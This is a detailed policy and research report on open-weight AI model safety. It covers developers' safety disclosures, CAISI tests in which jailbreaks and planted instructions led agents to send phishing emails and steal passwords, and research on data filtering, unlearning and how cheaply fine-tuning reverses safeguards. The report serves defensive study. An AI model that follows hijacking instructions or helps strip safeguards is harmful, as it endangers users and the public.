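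The inference is plausible for a weaker model, but the gap between Glimmer and Muse Spark varies by test. Glimmer scored 37.0% and Muse Spark 49.7% on a test of practical virology, while they scored 86.5% and 88.4% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology. Glimmer's score on the multiple-choice test is therefore close to that of a model that Meta considered high risk without safeguards. Meta's lower rating for Glimmer depends on the harder tests and on Meta's own assessment of the practical obstacles an attacker would face.

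Meta trained Glimmer to refuse harmful requests and to resist instructions that attackers hide in the material an agent reads. The model card lists no test of how long this training lasts if a user tries to remove it. The card sensibly recommends that businesses add their own guardrails, but an attacker running the model would not add them.

Independent researchers can check some of this because Meta also published compressed versions of Glimmer that run on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. A small group could run public cyber tests on these versions to see whether the inferred rating holds.

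Glimmer's licence, Apache 2.0, also lacks the bans on harmful uses that Meta wrote into its Llama licences. Those bans were hard to enforce, so their absence probably matters little. Overall, Meta has documented its closed models in great detail, but its new open model much less thoroughly.

### DeepSeek and Alibaba

DeepSeek published its most detailed safety evidence in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, which appeared in *Nature* in September 2025, eight months after the model's release. DeepSeek tested R1 on six public benchmarks, including HarmBench, BBQ (which tests for social bias) and XSTest (which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests that look harmful). All six were written outside DeepSeek, one of them by Anthropic, another AI developer. DeepSeek judged R1's safety without added filters to be moderate, about the same as that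 of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and better with DeepSeek's filters.

Those filters first search a conversation for suspicious words and then have another DeepSeek model review it. DeepSeek published the review instructions in the paper and advised others who offer open models as a service to use similar controls. Someone who runs R1 at home has no such filter unless they build one.

Peer review probably improved the paper. The first report on R1, from January 2025, contained almost nothing about safety tests, and DeepSeek added material after *Nature*'s reviewers asked for it. A journal can therefore obtain information that a developer would not otherwise have published, although in this case it came too late to affect the release.

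The Future of Life Institute found no mention of tests for biological, chemical or cyber dangers in the documents for V4, DeepSeek's next major model after R1, which it released in April 2026. The R1 paper had not measured how much the model could help someone build a weapon either, so this doesn't prove that DeepSeek's documentation shrank. But DeepSeek had already shown it could write a safety report, and it did not extend that reporting to the dangers that matter more as models improve.

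DeepSeek's choice of tests also affects how capable its models look. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 was roughly level with American models about two months older. CAISI (2026) measured the eight-month lag using tests, some of them not public, that it chose before seeing the results. Developers who choose their own safety tests could make their models look safer in the same way.

The Future of Life Institute credits Alibaba with better benchmark scores than expected and with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to act against instructions. Alibaba has safety staff in both the Qwen team and its security department. But the documents for Qwen 3.5 Max mention no tests for biological, chemical or cyber dangers, and Alibaba has not published a framework.

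Outsiders have examined Qwen models less often than DeepSeek's, at least in public tests of their safeguards. In Meta's comparison, attackers who hid instructions in the material an agent was using succeeded 40.3% of the time against Qwen3.6-27B, 28.4% against Glimmer and 25.6% against Google's open model Gemma 4. Meta competes with Alibaba, so these figures need checking. *A Safety Report* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a broad safety evaluation by academics at Fudan University and elsewhere, also covers a Qwen model that handles images, alongside American and other Chinese systems.

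### Tests of safeguards by CAISI and SaferAI

In September 2025 CAISI published results from 19 benchmarks for four American models and DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, still answered 94% of overtly malicious requests with a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

CAISI also built agents on R1-0528 and planted malicious instructions for them to encounter. These agents were 12 times as likely to follow the instructions as agents built on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

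CAISI did this work under orders to assess "adversary" AI, and the Commerce Secretary used it to argue that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". These aims may have affected which results the announcement emphasised. It reported, for example, how often the models repeated Chinese government narratives. But the difference between 94% and 8% is too large to dismiss as a matter of emphasis. One of the American models, gpt-oss, also has open weights. The announcement doesn't give its separate score, which would help show how much of the difference comes from training and how much from filters on hosted services.

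When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro the following spring, it published results on ability and cost but none on safeguards. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) provides better evidence on V4's safeguards because it used DeepSeek V4 for comparison. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models in the test, but much more often than the American ones. V4's biology safeguards therefore still seem weaker than those of the American models, though the test measured only whether models answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were right.

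The same report shows that refusals depend heavily on how a request is worded. CAISI gave the models 30 cyber requests with a clearly malicious purpose, first unaltered and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them both times. It then refused none of ten tasks that had no openly malicious purpose but involved building working exploits for known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome.

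Ten is a small number. A model that refused a quarter of such tasks would still get through ten without refusing any about one time in 18:

0.75^10 ≈ 0.056

The result is therefore good evidence that GLM-5.2 rarely refuses this kind of work, but it can't show that it never does.

This may also explain why GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks in SaferAI's test. If those tasks had no openly malicious purpose, SaferAI's result agrees with CAISI's result on exploit tasks and differs from its result on openly malicious requests. This explanation is tentative because The Next Web, which relied on TechCrunch's reporting, did not give the number of tasks or their wording.

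CAISI ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights without filters, and the American models with the filters their customers normally get. This is the right comparison for someone deciding which system an attacker would find easier to misuse, but it is less useful to a Chinese training team because it doesn't separate the effects of training and filters. To help that team, researchers should test every model without filters where possible.

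Closed models also fail under attack. The Next Web reports that the research group FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. xAI and Google can at least patch these models.

Z.ai was more cautious with its next model, GLM-5.3. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company published the model's scores on two public cyber tests and held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated it. Nothing shows that CAISI's or SaferAI's results caused the delay, but Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba could copy the practice with little effort.

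### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. Its staff collect the evidence, and seven outside experts give the grades, each in the areas they know. The experts use no fixed weights, so two of them may value the same evidence differently. A company's final score is the average of its scores in the six areas.

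| | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Current harms | Overall score, out of 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | D+ | C- | D- | 1.32 |
| Alibaba | F | D- | C- | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | F | F | 0.33 |
| Anthropic, the highest score | C+ | B- | B- | 2.66 |

A company that discloses little gets a lower grade, because the institute relies mainly on public documents and can't tell whether the company is careless or secretive. Meta answered the institute's survey, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. After the previous edition, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to a news story carried by LexisNexis.

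One indicator rewards companies for answering the institute's survey, and another rewards them for endorsing a 2025 statement the institute organised against building superintelligence. If all indicators within an area counted equally, these two would make up about 3% of the overall score, which is too little to explain why Mistral and DeepSeek scored so low.

For anyone interested in open weights, a bigger limitation is that the evidence ends on 3 June 2026, before Meta released Glimmer and Mistral released Shieldstral. Meta's grade for risk assessment is based on Muse Spark, a closed model, so it shows little about how Meta treats its open models.

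Since the winter edition, Meta has risen from D to D+, Alibaba has stayed at D-, and DeepSeek has fallen from D to F. The new edition added two indicators and one reviewer, so a small change in grade is weak evidence that a company's practices changed. Meta's higher grade is at least consistent with what it has published. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found major gaps in Meta's disclosure and suggested that the company's new framework might lead to better reports. Meta published its Muse Spark report a few months later.

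### Why some practices spread and others don't

Outside research has most often reached these developers as something they could run or train on at once.

| Outside work | Who made it | Who used it |
|---|---|---|
| List of hazards | MLCommons, with Meta's participation | Meta, for Llama Guard |
| HarmBench | Academics and a non-profit | DeepSeek, for R1; Alibaba, for Qwen3Guard |
| AgentHarm | Gray Swan AI and the British institute, with others | Meta, for Muse Spark |
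| CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws | University of California, Berkeley | Meta, for Muse Spark; Z.ai, for GLM-5.3 |
| ExploitBench, a test of building exploits | Carnegie Mellon University | CAISI, for GLM-5.2; Z.ai, for GLM-5.3 |
| Public safety datasets | Not named in the announcement | Mistral, for Shieldstral |

All of these have reached the fourth level of uptake, practice. None has clearly reached the fifth, because a test score doesn't show that anyone is safer. ExploitBench is the most encouraging case. CAISI used it on one Z.ai model in the summer, and Z.ai published its own ExploitBench results for its next model. Z.ai had reported no cyber results for GLM-5.2.

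Other practices are much rarer. We found no public account of any of the four removing dangerous biology from its open models' training data, or testing before release how well its safeguards survive fine-tuning. According to the Future of Life Institute, none of the nine companies ran a controlled trial of how much its flagship model helps people cause harm, and almost none had an independent review of its safety evaluations. The closed labs share these last two failings, so releasing open weights can't be the main reason for them.

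Time and expense explain part of this pattern. A developer can run a public benchmark in a few days, whereas a trial with volunteers takes months, and filtering training data means deciding what to remove before an expensive training run. But time and expense can't explain why Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba have no published safety framework, since METR's public-domain template makes one easy to write. A framework may, however, oblige a company to delay a profitable model.

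Law better explains which companies have published safety frameworks. All five that have done so in the Future of Life Institute's index are American or American-owned, and the institute notes that they wrote fuller versions as American and European deadlines approached. DeepSeek and Alibaba face Chinese rules that prioritize political content, so they have little legal reason to publish tests of their models' biological weapons risks.

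Mistral signed the EU Code but still has no public framework. The Code lets it report to the AI Office in private. A legal duty to assess risks may change what a company does without giving outsiders anything to read, so researchers who want public evidence need rules that require publication.

Reputation probably matters too, mainly when a developer wants something from the people questioning it. DeepSeek wanted a paper in *Nature* and answered the reviewers, but it had no such reason to answer the Future of Life Institute's survey. Meta, which wants customers to trust an assistant built on Muse Spark, published unfavourable results along with favourable ones.

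Four developers are too few to separate these causes properly. Meta is richer than Mistral, faces different laws and has more users to reassure, and any of these could explain why it publishes more. But all three give developers reason to prefer outside work that is cheap to run and doesn't commit them to withholding a model. A test of whether safeguards survive fine-tuning could be cheap enough if it ran on one graphics card within a day. Avoiding the commitment would be harder, because a bad result would be a reason not to publish the weights.

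## Building safeguards that survive the release of model weights

Users can remove any external filter from an open-weight model and train the model further. A safeguard that survives release therefore has to depend on what the model never learned, or on what is hard for it to relearn.

In a March 2026 review, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues conclude that enough further training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. Developers can only make this harder, so the useful measure of a safeguard is its tamper resistance, meaning how much further training it withstands.

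Developers can filter hazardous text out of the training data, remove knowledge from a finished model, or train the model to resist tampering. Filtering has the best record so far, but it works only for some dangers, and in the published tests, reversing it has taken little effort with the right data.

### Filtering the training data

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Filtering changes the text used in this stage.

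1. Experts decide which knowledge the model should lack and label examples of text that contains it.
2. The developer trains a classifier on these examples and uses it to score the training data.
3. The developer removes everything above a chosen score, and may add harmless text to make up for the loss.
4. It trains the model from scratch on what remains.
5. It compares the result with a model of the same size that read the unfiltered data.

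The third step is hard, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a developer has one trillion tokens, of which 0.1% are hazardous. Its filter catches 95% of the hazardous text but also wrongly removes 2% of the harmless text.

| | Hazardous tokens | Harmless tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 1 billion | 999 billion |
| Removed | 950 million | About 20 billion |
| Remaining | 50 million | About 979 billion |

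Less than 5% of the removed text was hazardous. The developer could add a second, more accurate classifier to recheck whatever the first one flagged. If it restored 90% of the flagged harmless text but also 5% of the flagged hazardous text, the amount of harmless text lost would fall from 20 billion tokens to 2 billion. The amount of hazardous text left in the training data would nearly double, to 97.5 million tokens.

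The 2% of harmless text removed by mistake is probably concentrated in subjects close to the hazardous one. If half of those 20 billion tokens came from a biology collection of 40 billion tokens, the model would lose a quarter of that collection.

A filter can avoid some of this damage by removing individual tokens and keeping the rest of the document. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trying to preserve the closely related field of biology. Token filtering reduced medical ability as much as document filtering did, with less damage to biology ability. It also had more effect on larger models. At 1.8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a 7,000th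 of the computing power. For document filtering, the fraction was about a 30th.

A model that knows nothing about a subject might fail to recognise questions it should refuse. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

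### Removing knowledge after training

Retraining a large model from scratch is expensive, so many researchers have tried to remove knowledge from a finished one, an approach called unlearning.

1. The researchers collect hazardous texts for the model to forget and ordinary texts whose content it should retain.
2. They record the model's internal activity as it processes both.
3. They adjust the weights to disrupt the activity on hazardous texts while keeping the activity on ordinary texts as it was.
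4. They test whether the model can still answer questions on each subject.

Methods differ mainly in the third step. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) pushes the activity on hazardous texts towards a random pattern. Circuit breaking makes that activity as unlike the original pattern as possible, which here means at right angles to it.

Unlearning takes far less computing power than a new pretraining run, and the resulting model can appear to lack the same knowledge as a model trained on filtered data. But the effect rarely lasts. Casper said that safeguards added after pretraining usually withstand a few dozen steps of hostile training, and a couple of hundred at best. Each step adjusts the weights once, using a small batch of text.

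This is probably because unlearning makes knowledge harder to reach without erasing it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deep Ignorance* that it is hard to change a model's internal knowledge after pretraining deeply enough to prevent its recovery. An unlearned model may therefore only have to regain access to a subject that a model trained on filtered data would have to learn.

### Training a model to resist tampering

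Tamper-resistant training tries to prepare for the attack. The developer simulates further training by a hostile user and adjusts the original weights so that this training achieves as little as possible. In general form, the developer looks for the weights θ that minimise

K(θ) + λ × average of H(a(θ)) over all a in A

K(θ) is the model's error on ordinary tasks, which should stay low. Each a is one simulated course of further training, and a(θ) is the weights it would produce. A is the set of these simulations. H measures a model's hazardous capability after such training, which should also be low. λ sets how much ordinary performance the developer will give up for safety.

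Suppose one version of a model has an ordinary error of 2.00 and a hazard score of 0.60 after simulated training. A second version has an error of 2.10 and a hazard score of 0.30. With λ = 0.2, the totals are 2.12 and 2.16, so the developer would choose the first version. With λ = 1, they are 2.60 and 2.40, so the developer would choose the second.

In practice, the developer copies the model, trains the copy as an attacker might, measures what the copy can do, and changes the original so that the next copy will do worse. Repeating this many times takes a lot of compute. Averaging the hazard scores can also hide a weakness. If nine simulations end with a score of 0.2 and the tenth with 0.9, the average is only 0.27, but an attacker needs only one attack that works. Using the highest score instead of the average would fix this for the attacks in A, but not for attacks the developer did not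 simulate.

The approach looked promising in 2024, when researchers introduced a method called TAR. O'Brien and colleagues report that in later tests TAR held up poorly under further training, made models less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. They left it out of their own comparison because it was expensive and delicate to run.

Its apparent durability also depended on the test settings. Casper and colleagues report that the inventors of such defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, whereas other researchers testing similar defences usually break them within several hundred training steps. Different units may explain part of this gap, since one step usually covers several examples. But defences that survived one form of tampering failed against others, so a developer shouldn't rely on a durability figure that only the inventor has measured.

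### The Deep Ignorance experiment

The best-known test of filtering came in August 2025 from the non-profit research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They wanted models that lacked knowledge related to biological weapons but were otherwise normal.

Their filter had two stages. A program first searched each document for listed terms such as "pathogen" and kept those with fewer than two, which were over 90% of the total. A small classifier then judged the rest by their meaning. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, and the whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 graphics processors.

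The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list flagged, about 8% of those in the main phase of training. A milder version used the classifier only on data for the final phase. Every model was still trained on the same number of tokens, so a filtered model couldn't do worse just because it had less training.

The standard multiple-choice test of this knowledge was easy to game. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. In a second version, the model had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives.

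They compared filtering with circuit breaking.

| Test | Filtering | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Model as released | About chance level when it couldn't see the alternatives | Slightly better than filtering on multiple choice |
| Further training on harmless text | Still ignorant | Knowledge soon returned |
| Further training on hazardous text | Resistant for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens | Less than a tenth as resistant |
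| Answer supplied in the prompt | Failed | Resisted |
| Hazardous training and supplied answer together | Failed | Failed |

O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering did not lower scores on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. They caution that the filters removed a lot of text and may have had effects these tests missed. The result for harmless training is especially useful to ordinary businesses, which could adapt a filtered model to their own documents without accidentally restoring the dangerous knowledge.

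The main weakness of filtering training data is that a model can still use information it wasn't trained on if the prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the relevant abstract, models trained on filtered data answered about as well as those trained on unfiltered data. An agent that can search the web could find such texts by itself.

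This may matter less than the scores suggest, because a person who has the paper can read it without a model. Casper and colleagues also point out that human experts search more effectively than beginners, so a model ignorant of biology might be worse at finding the right paper. Nobody had tested this directly in large models. A model could still explain a paper to someone who couldn't follow it alone, and filtering doesn't prevent that.

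Combining filtering with circuit breaking gave the best protection overall. The researchers also tried teaching the filtered models false information about biological threats, but this brought no clear benefit and often raised the models' scores on the real questions. They suspect that text that sounded biological taught the models enough to guess better.

The models were also small and fairly weak. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the original test, and they didn't turn the models into chatbots. The experiment strongly supports the claim that filtering outlasts unlearning, but it is weak evidence of how a filtered frontier model would behave.

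### What later studies added

Later work has confirmed that filtering outlasts unlearning, but also suggests that filtering is only modestly strong in absolute terms. Rathi and Radford found that their largest model needed 13 times as much further training to regain its medical performance after token removal as after RMU, an unlearning method. After document filtering, it needed only 1.5 times as much as after RMU.

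In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents from the training data, then used some of them as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting the removed text. A model of about one billion parameters then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to match an unfiltered model's predictions, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The advantage over filtering alone grew with model size, from about 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest. General performance changed little, though the largest model lost somewhat more of its biology knowledge than with filtering alone.

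In absolute terms, 2.09 million tokens is tiny, about a ten-thousandth of the roughly 20 billion tokens on which Glarou and Jaggi trained the model. The figure for filtering alone is about 3,000 times smaller than the 300 million tokens in the Deep Ignorance experiment.

The two experiments measured different things, so neither number shows how durable filtering is in general. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical text, and a model might catch up on that by picking up vocabulary and style before it has learned many facts. O'Brien and colleagues used larger models and asked them factual questions about another subject.

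Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, they report that removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting the properties of such proteins and left their other abilities largely intact. The effect grew with model size.

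Restoring the lost performance cost less than $80 in computing, even for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the safeguard in Deep Ignorance would cost less than $100 if suitable text were already available. In the protein experiments, the cost rose with model size, but the experiments included too few large models to predict the cost for one a hundred times bigger.

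A small university group can contribute to this research. Glarou and Jaggi trained their smallest model, with 113 million parameters, on a single graphics processor, and published their code. But the effect of their method varied greatly with model size, so a group should train models of at least three sizes before telling a developer what to expect. O'Brien and colleagues released their models, so other groups can test new safeguards on them without paying for pretraining.

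### Developers that filter

Several developers report filtering their data for safety, but few describe what they removed. Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open-weight language models of 2025. Six mentioned selecting data for safety, including those for Alibaba's Qwen3, Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. The reports for DeepSeek-R1 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 didn't mention it.

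A regulator learns little even from a positive answer. Some of the six reports described data for later safety training, which leaves the knowledge from pretraining in place. Others may have referred to the common practice of blocking adult or toxic websites, which wouldn't remove a paper on virology. Filtering can also fail, and Casper and colleagues cite one ineffective attempt on gpt-oss.

The developers of two biology models have each named a category of data they left out of training that an outsider can check, which most language-model developers have not done. Maiwald and colleagues report that the training data for Evo 2, a model of DNA, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins.

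### Reporting durability to a developer or regulator

"Withstands 10,000 steps" is a poor way to report durability, because a step has no fixed size. In the Deep Ignorance experiment, a step covered about 33,000 tokens, and in the protein experiment it covered eight times as many. Computing power is a better unit. A common approximation is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For the longest training run in Deep Ignorance, this gives 6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million, or about 1.3 × 10^19 operations. Restoring the largest protein model took between 1.4 × 10^19 and 2.4 × 10^19 operations. The two runs therefore used fairly similar amounts of computation, although their step counts can't be compared directly.

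A developer or regulator needs to compare a model's hazardous capability, at several levels of cost, with that of an unfiltered model of the same size. The invented scores below are percentages of correct answers on a test where guessing gives 25%.

| Spent on further training | Unfiltered model | Filtered model | Unlearned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 28 | 27 |
| $100 | 64 | 35 | 61 |
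| $1,000 | 66 | 48 | 65 |
| $10,000 | 67 | 61 | 67 |

Before any further training, the unlearned model looks slightly safer than the filtered one. After $100 of further training, it has passed the unfiltered model's original score, while the filtered model needs between $1,000 and $10,000 of training to do so. A developer who saw only the first row would choose the wrong model.

The unfiltered column matters because further training improves the unfiltered model too. At $10,000, the filtered model has passed the original score of 60 but is still six points behind an unfiltered model that received the same training. A regulator should use the first comparison to judge whether the safeguard has gone and the second to judge whether it still makes any difference.

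Maiwald and colleagues counted the cost of computing but not the cost of finding and preparing suitable sequences. They considered this reasonable because most of the relevant protein data is public. For text about weapons, finding and preparing the data could cost far more than the computing, so a report should list that cost separately. The report should also give the model's ordinary abilities before and after the safeguard, its response to harmless further training, and its scores when the prompt contains the answer.

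The resources used in a successful test attack are an upper limit on what an attacker needs, because a better attacker might need less. It helps to have a second team run its own tests and to report whichever team's successful attack used the fewest resources. Reports should also include the range of uncertainty in the measurement. Maiwald and colleagues tested their models only at intervals during further training, so they reported the amount of training needed for recovery as a range.

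Researchers can publish such a table without publishing instructions. O'Brien and colleagues did not release the text they filtered out, and Maiwald and colleagues withheld their models, the removed data and the training code. A group could give those details to a government institute that wants to repeat the test. Under the EU Code, safeguards should be robust to fine-tuning, but the Code does not specify how robust. The AI Office could use a table of this kind to compare two providers' claims.

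Developers can use the table to decide whether to release a model's weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), whose contributors include Z.ai staff, argues that developers should set more cautious warning thresholds for open releases because they can't rely on controls around the model afterwards. On the invented figures, a developer worried about attackers with $10,000 should judge the filtered model by its score of 61, not 28.

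### What remains unsolved

Casper and colleagues list 16 open problems for open-weight models. For filtering, the most basic problem is determining which dangers it works against. It works best on large bodies of precise knowledge, such as the parts of biology that matter for weapons. It seems to work poorly on narrow scientific topics and on tendencies such as producing toxic text, which a model can pick up without special facts. Cyberattacks are a hard case because finding a flaw and fixing it require much of the same knowledge.

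Nobody knows how thorough a filter has to be for the largest models. Larger models learn more from each example, so the 50 million hazardous tokens in the earlier calculation might be too few to make a small model dangerous but enough for a large one. A model may also work out dangerous facts from harmless documents. Filters also have to handle many languages, images and video. Mistakes are expensive because a developer may only discover them at the end of a training run and then have to train the model again.

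Casper and colleagues also know of no defence against information supplied in the prompt that withstands tampering.

Testing has also fallen behind. They found only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it under malicious fine-tuning before release. Most research has studied fine-tuning and neglected other ways to alter a model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes tests under malicious fine-tuning in its agenda for open-weight models, along with better data selection and more durable unlearning.

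One of the less familiar problems is how a developer could prove that it left certain data out of training without revealing the data it used. Cryptography makes this possible in principle, and a regulator could then check a claim about filtering that it now has to take on trust. For the largest models, the proof still requires far too much computation.

Casper and colleagues add that private companies have little incentive to develop strong safeguards for open models. A company pays for the filtering, and its model may lose some useful ability, while most of the benefit goes to the public. Governments therefore have good reason to fund this research, as Britain did by letting its institute's staff work on Deep Ignorance.

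### Whether such safeguards only delay misuse

Critics can argue that a safeguard that costs $100 to reverse is barely a safeguard. O'Brien and colleagues concede much of this. Someone who can run 100 steps of further training almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands, and the extra steps cost very little.

Sharing retrained models makes the problem worse. Suppose 1,000 people would ask a model for help with a pathogen, and 20 of them know how to retrain it. Filtering denies help to the other 980 as long as those 20 keep their versions private. Once one of them uploads a retrained copy, the rest only have to find it. Hosting sites could take such copies down, but Casper and colleagues say sites such as Hugging Face struggle to identify models that break their rules.

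The best reply is that the $100 estimate assumes the attacker already has good training text. O'Brien and colleagues note that the collection they used, together with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to make, although it covers fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. An attacker would need expert help to assemble the truly dangerous version, and a person with that much expertise has less need of the model. But O'Brien and colleagues admit that nobody knows how good the data must be for an attack to work. The reply also fails for protein models, because most of the relevant sequences are public.

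A model's size provides some further protection. Tse and colleagues point out that the largest open-weight models need substantial computing power and skill to run and retrain, which limits this risk mainly to well-resourced groups. This helps against a lone amateur but not against a state or a rich criminal organisation, and it will help less as computing gets cheaper.

The delay gained by filtering can still be valuable if someone uses the time to prepare, but otherwise it only postpones the same harm. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel treat safeguards as one of three protections, alongside a better-prepared society and common standards for release. For example, a company that makes DNA to order could screen its orders more strictly, which would obstruct even an attacker who had already obtained the recipe from a model.

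Common standards matter because an attacker can choose the least protected model. Özcan and colleagues note that within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting tests comparable to OpenAI's. If one developer filters its data and another publishes an equally capable unfiltered model a month later, the filter delays attackers by only a month.

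The critics are therefore right that filtering can't be relied on to stop a determined group with good data, and a developer worried about such a group should not publish the weights with filtering as the only safeguard. Their case is weaker for people who lack data or training skills, and for businesses that would restore dangerous knowledge by accident without filtering. For biology models, where getting the data is the attacker's easiest step, Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the models or to the most dangerous sequences. They found that their models needed data from a virus family to predict its proteins well, so restricting that data might work better than filtering it out of one model at a time.

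## Getting open-weight developers to use outside research

Open-weight developers already use many outside tests and datasets, so researchers can offer their work to them directly. Persuading developers to adopt a safeguard is harder, because the safeguard may weaken the model or delay its release. In that case, researchers may need help from someone who can influence the developer, such as a regulator, a large customer or a company that distributes its models.

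### Five routes to a developer

| Route | Who acts | What the research must contain | Evidence that the route works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct use | The team that trains or tests the model | Code, data or a model that runs as delivered | Good for tests and datasets, weak for safeguards |
| Legal duty | Regulators | A method any provider can follow, compared with current practice | Too early to judge |
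| Published tests | Outside testers and journals | Results on the developer's own model | A few suggestive cases |
| Pressure from buyers | Companies and public bodies | Losses the buyer itself would suffer | Weak, since buyers mostly add their own protections |
| Distribution | Platforms and hosting firms | A tool that checks many models automatically | Good for malicious files, weak for dangerous abilities |

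Developers can use a test directly if a team can run it in a few days, but a safeguard that changes the training needs more evidence, especially about its drawbacks.

Customers and journalists can read a published test whether or not the developer cooperates. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 after outsiders had tested GLM-5.2, so the outside testing may have influenced its decision. But the company may have had its own reasons, since the new model was also better at cyberattacks.

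Testers could get better evidence of their influence by keeping half their tasks secret and repeating the test on the next model. Suppose a model refuses 5 of 100 published tasks and 5 of 100 secret ones. If its successor refuses 80 published tasks and 75 secret ones, the developer has probably improved its safeguards. If it refuses 80 and 12, the developer has probably just trained it on the published tasks.

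In the text of the EU Code that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, signatories also promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who follow basic rules, and they normally can't delay publication of the results by more than 30 business days. Mistral is the only one of the four developers that has signed.

Buyers have more money at stake than testers, but they mostly care about things other than safety. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, told congressional investigators they choose models by performance, cost, latency and flexibility. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones, so a safer model would need a large advantage to make up the difference.

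DoorDash takes precautions, such as treating a model's outputs and proposed actions as untrusted. These protect DoorDash but give the developer little reason to improve the model. Research for buyers should therefore measure harm to the buyer, such as how often an attacker can trick a customer-service agent into issuing a refund. A developer that wants these customers might then make its models harder to hijack, though it would have no new reason to remove dangerous biological knowledge from them.

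American officials have focused more on where a model comes from than on how safe it is. They have considered making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to a Reuters story in the Hindustan Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, lists procurement bans among Washington's other measures. Neither approach rewards a Chinese developer for making its model safer, as a rule admitting any model that passed an independent safety test would.

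Platforms can check thousands of models at once. Hugging Face has integrated Guardian, a commercial scanner that checks models for backdoors and other security flaws. Özcan and colleagues report that it has found vulnerabilities in thousands of models. A platform will evidently adopt an outside tool that runs automatically and protects its users. Checking for dangerous knowledge would cost far more, because the platform would have to run each model and test its answers.

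Hosting firms run open models for customers who don't want to run them themselves. Airbnb says it uses Chinese models only through approved American providers. If such a provider put a guard model in front of every open model it served, it would cover all its customers without any action by the developers. But the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* says hosts compete on price, which pushes their charges towards the bare cost of computing. The guard model would therefore have to be very cheap to run.

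It also wouldn't affect anyone who runs the weights privately. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) similarly concludes that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

### What EU law requires of open models

The AI Act exempts developers from some paperwork if they publish a model under a free and open-source licence, together with its weights and information on its architecture and use. This exemption, set out in the European Commission's *Article 53*, doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

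| Duty | Open-source model without systemic risk | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Exempt | Required |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Exempt | Required |
| Representative in the EU, for foreign developers | Exempt | Required |
| Copyright policy and summary of training data | Required | Required |
| Evaluating and reducing systemic risks, reporting incidents, cybersecurity | Not required | Required |

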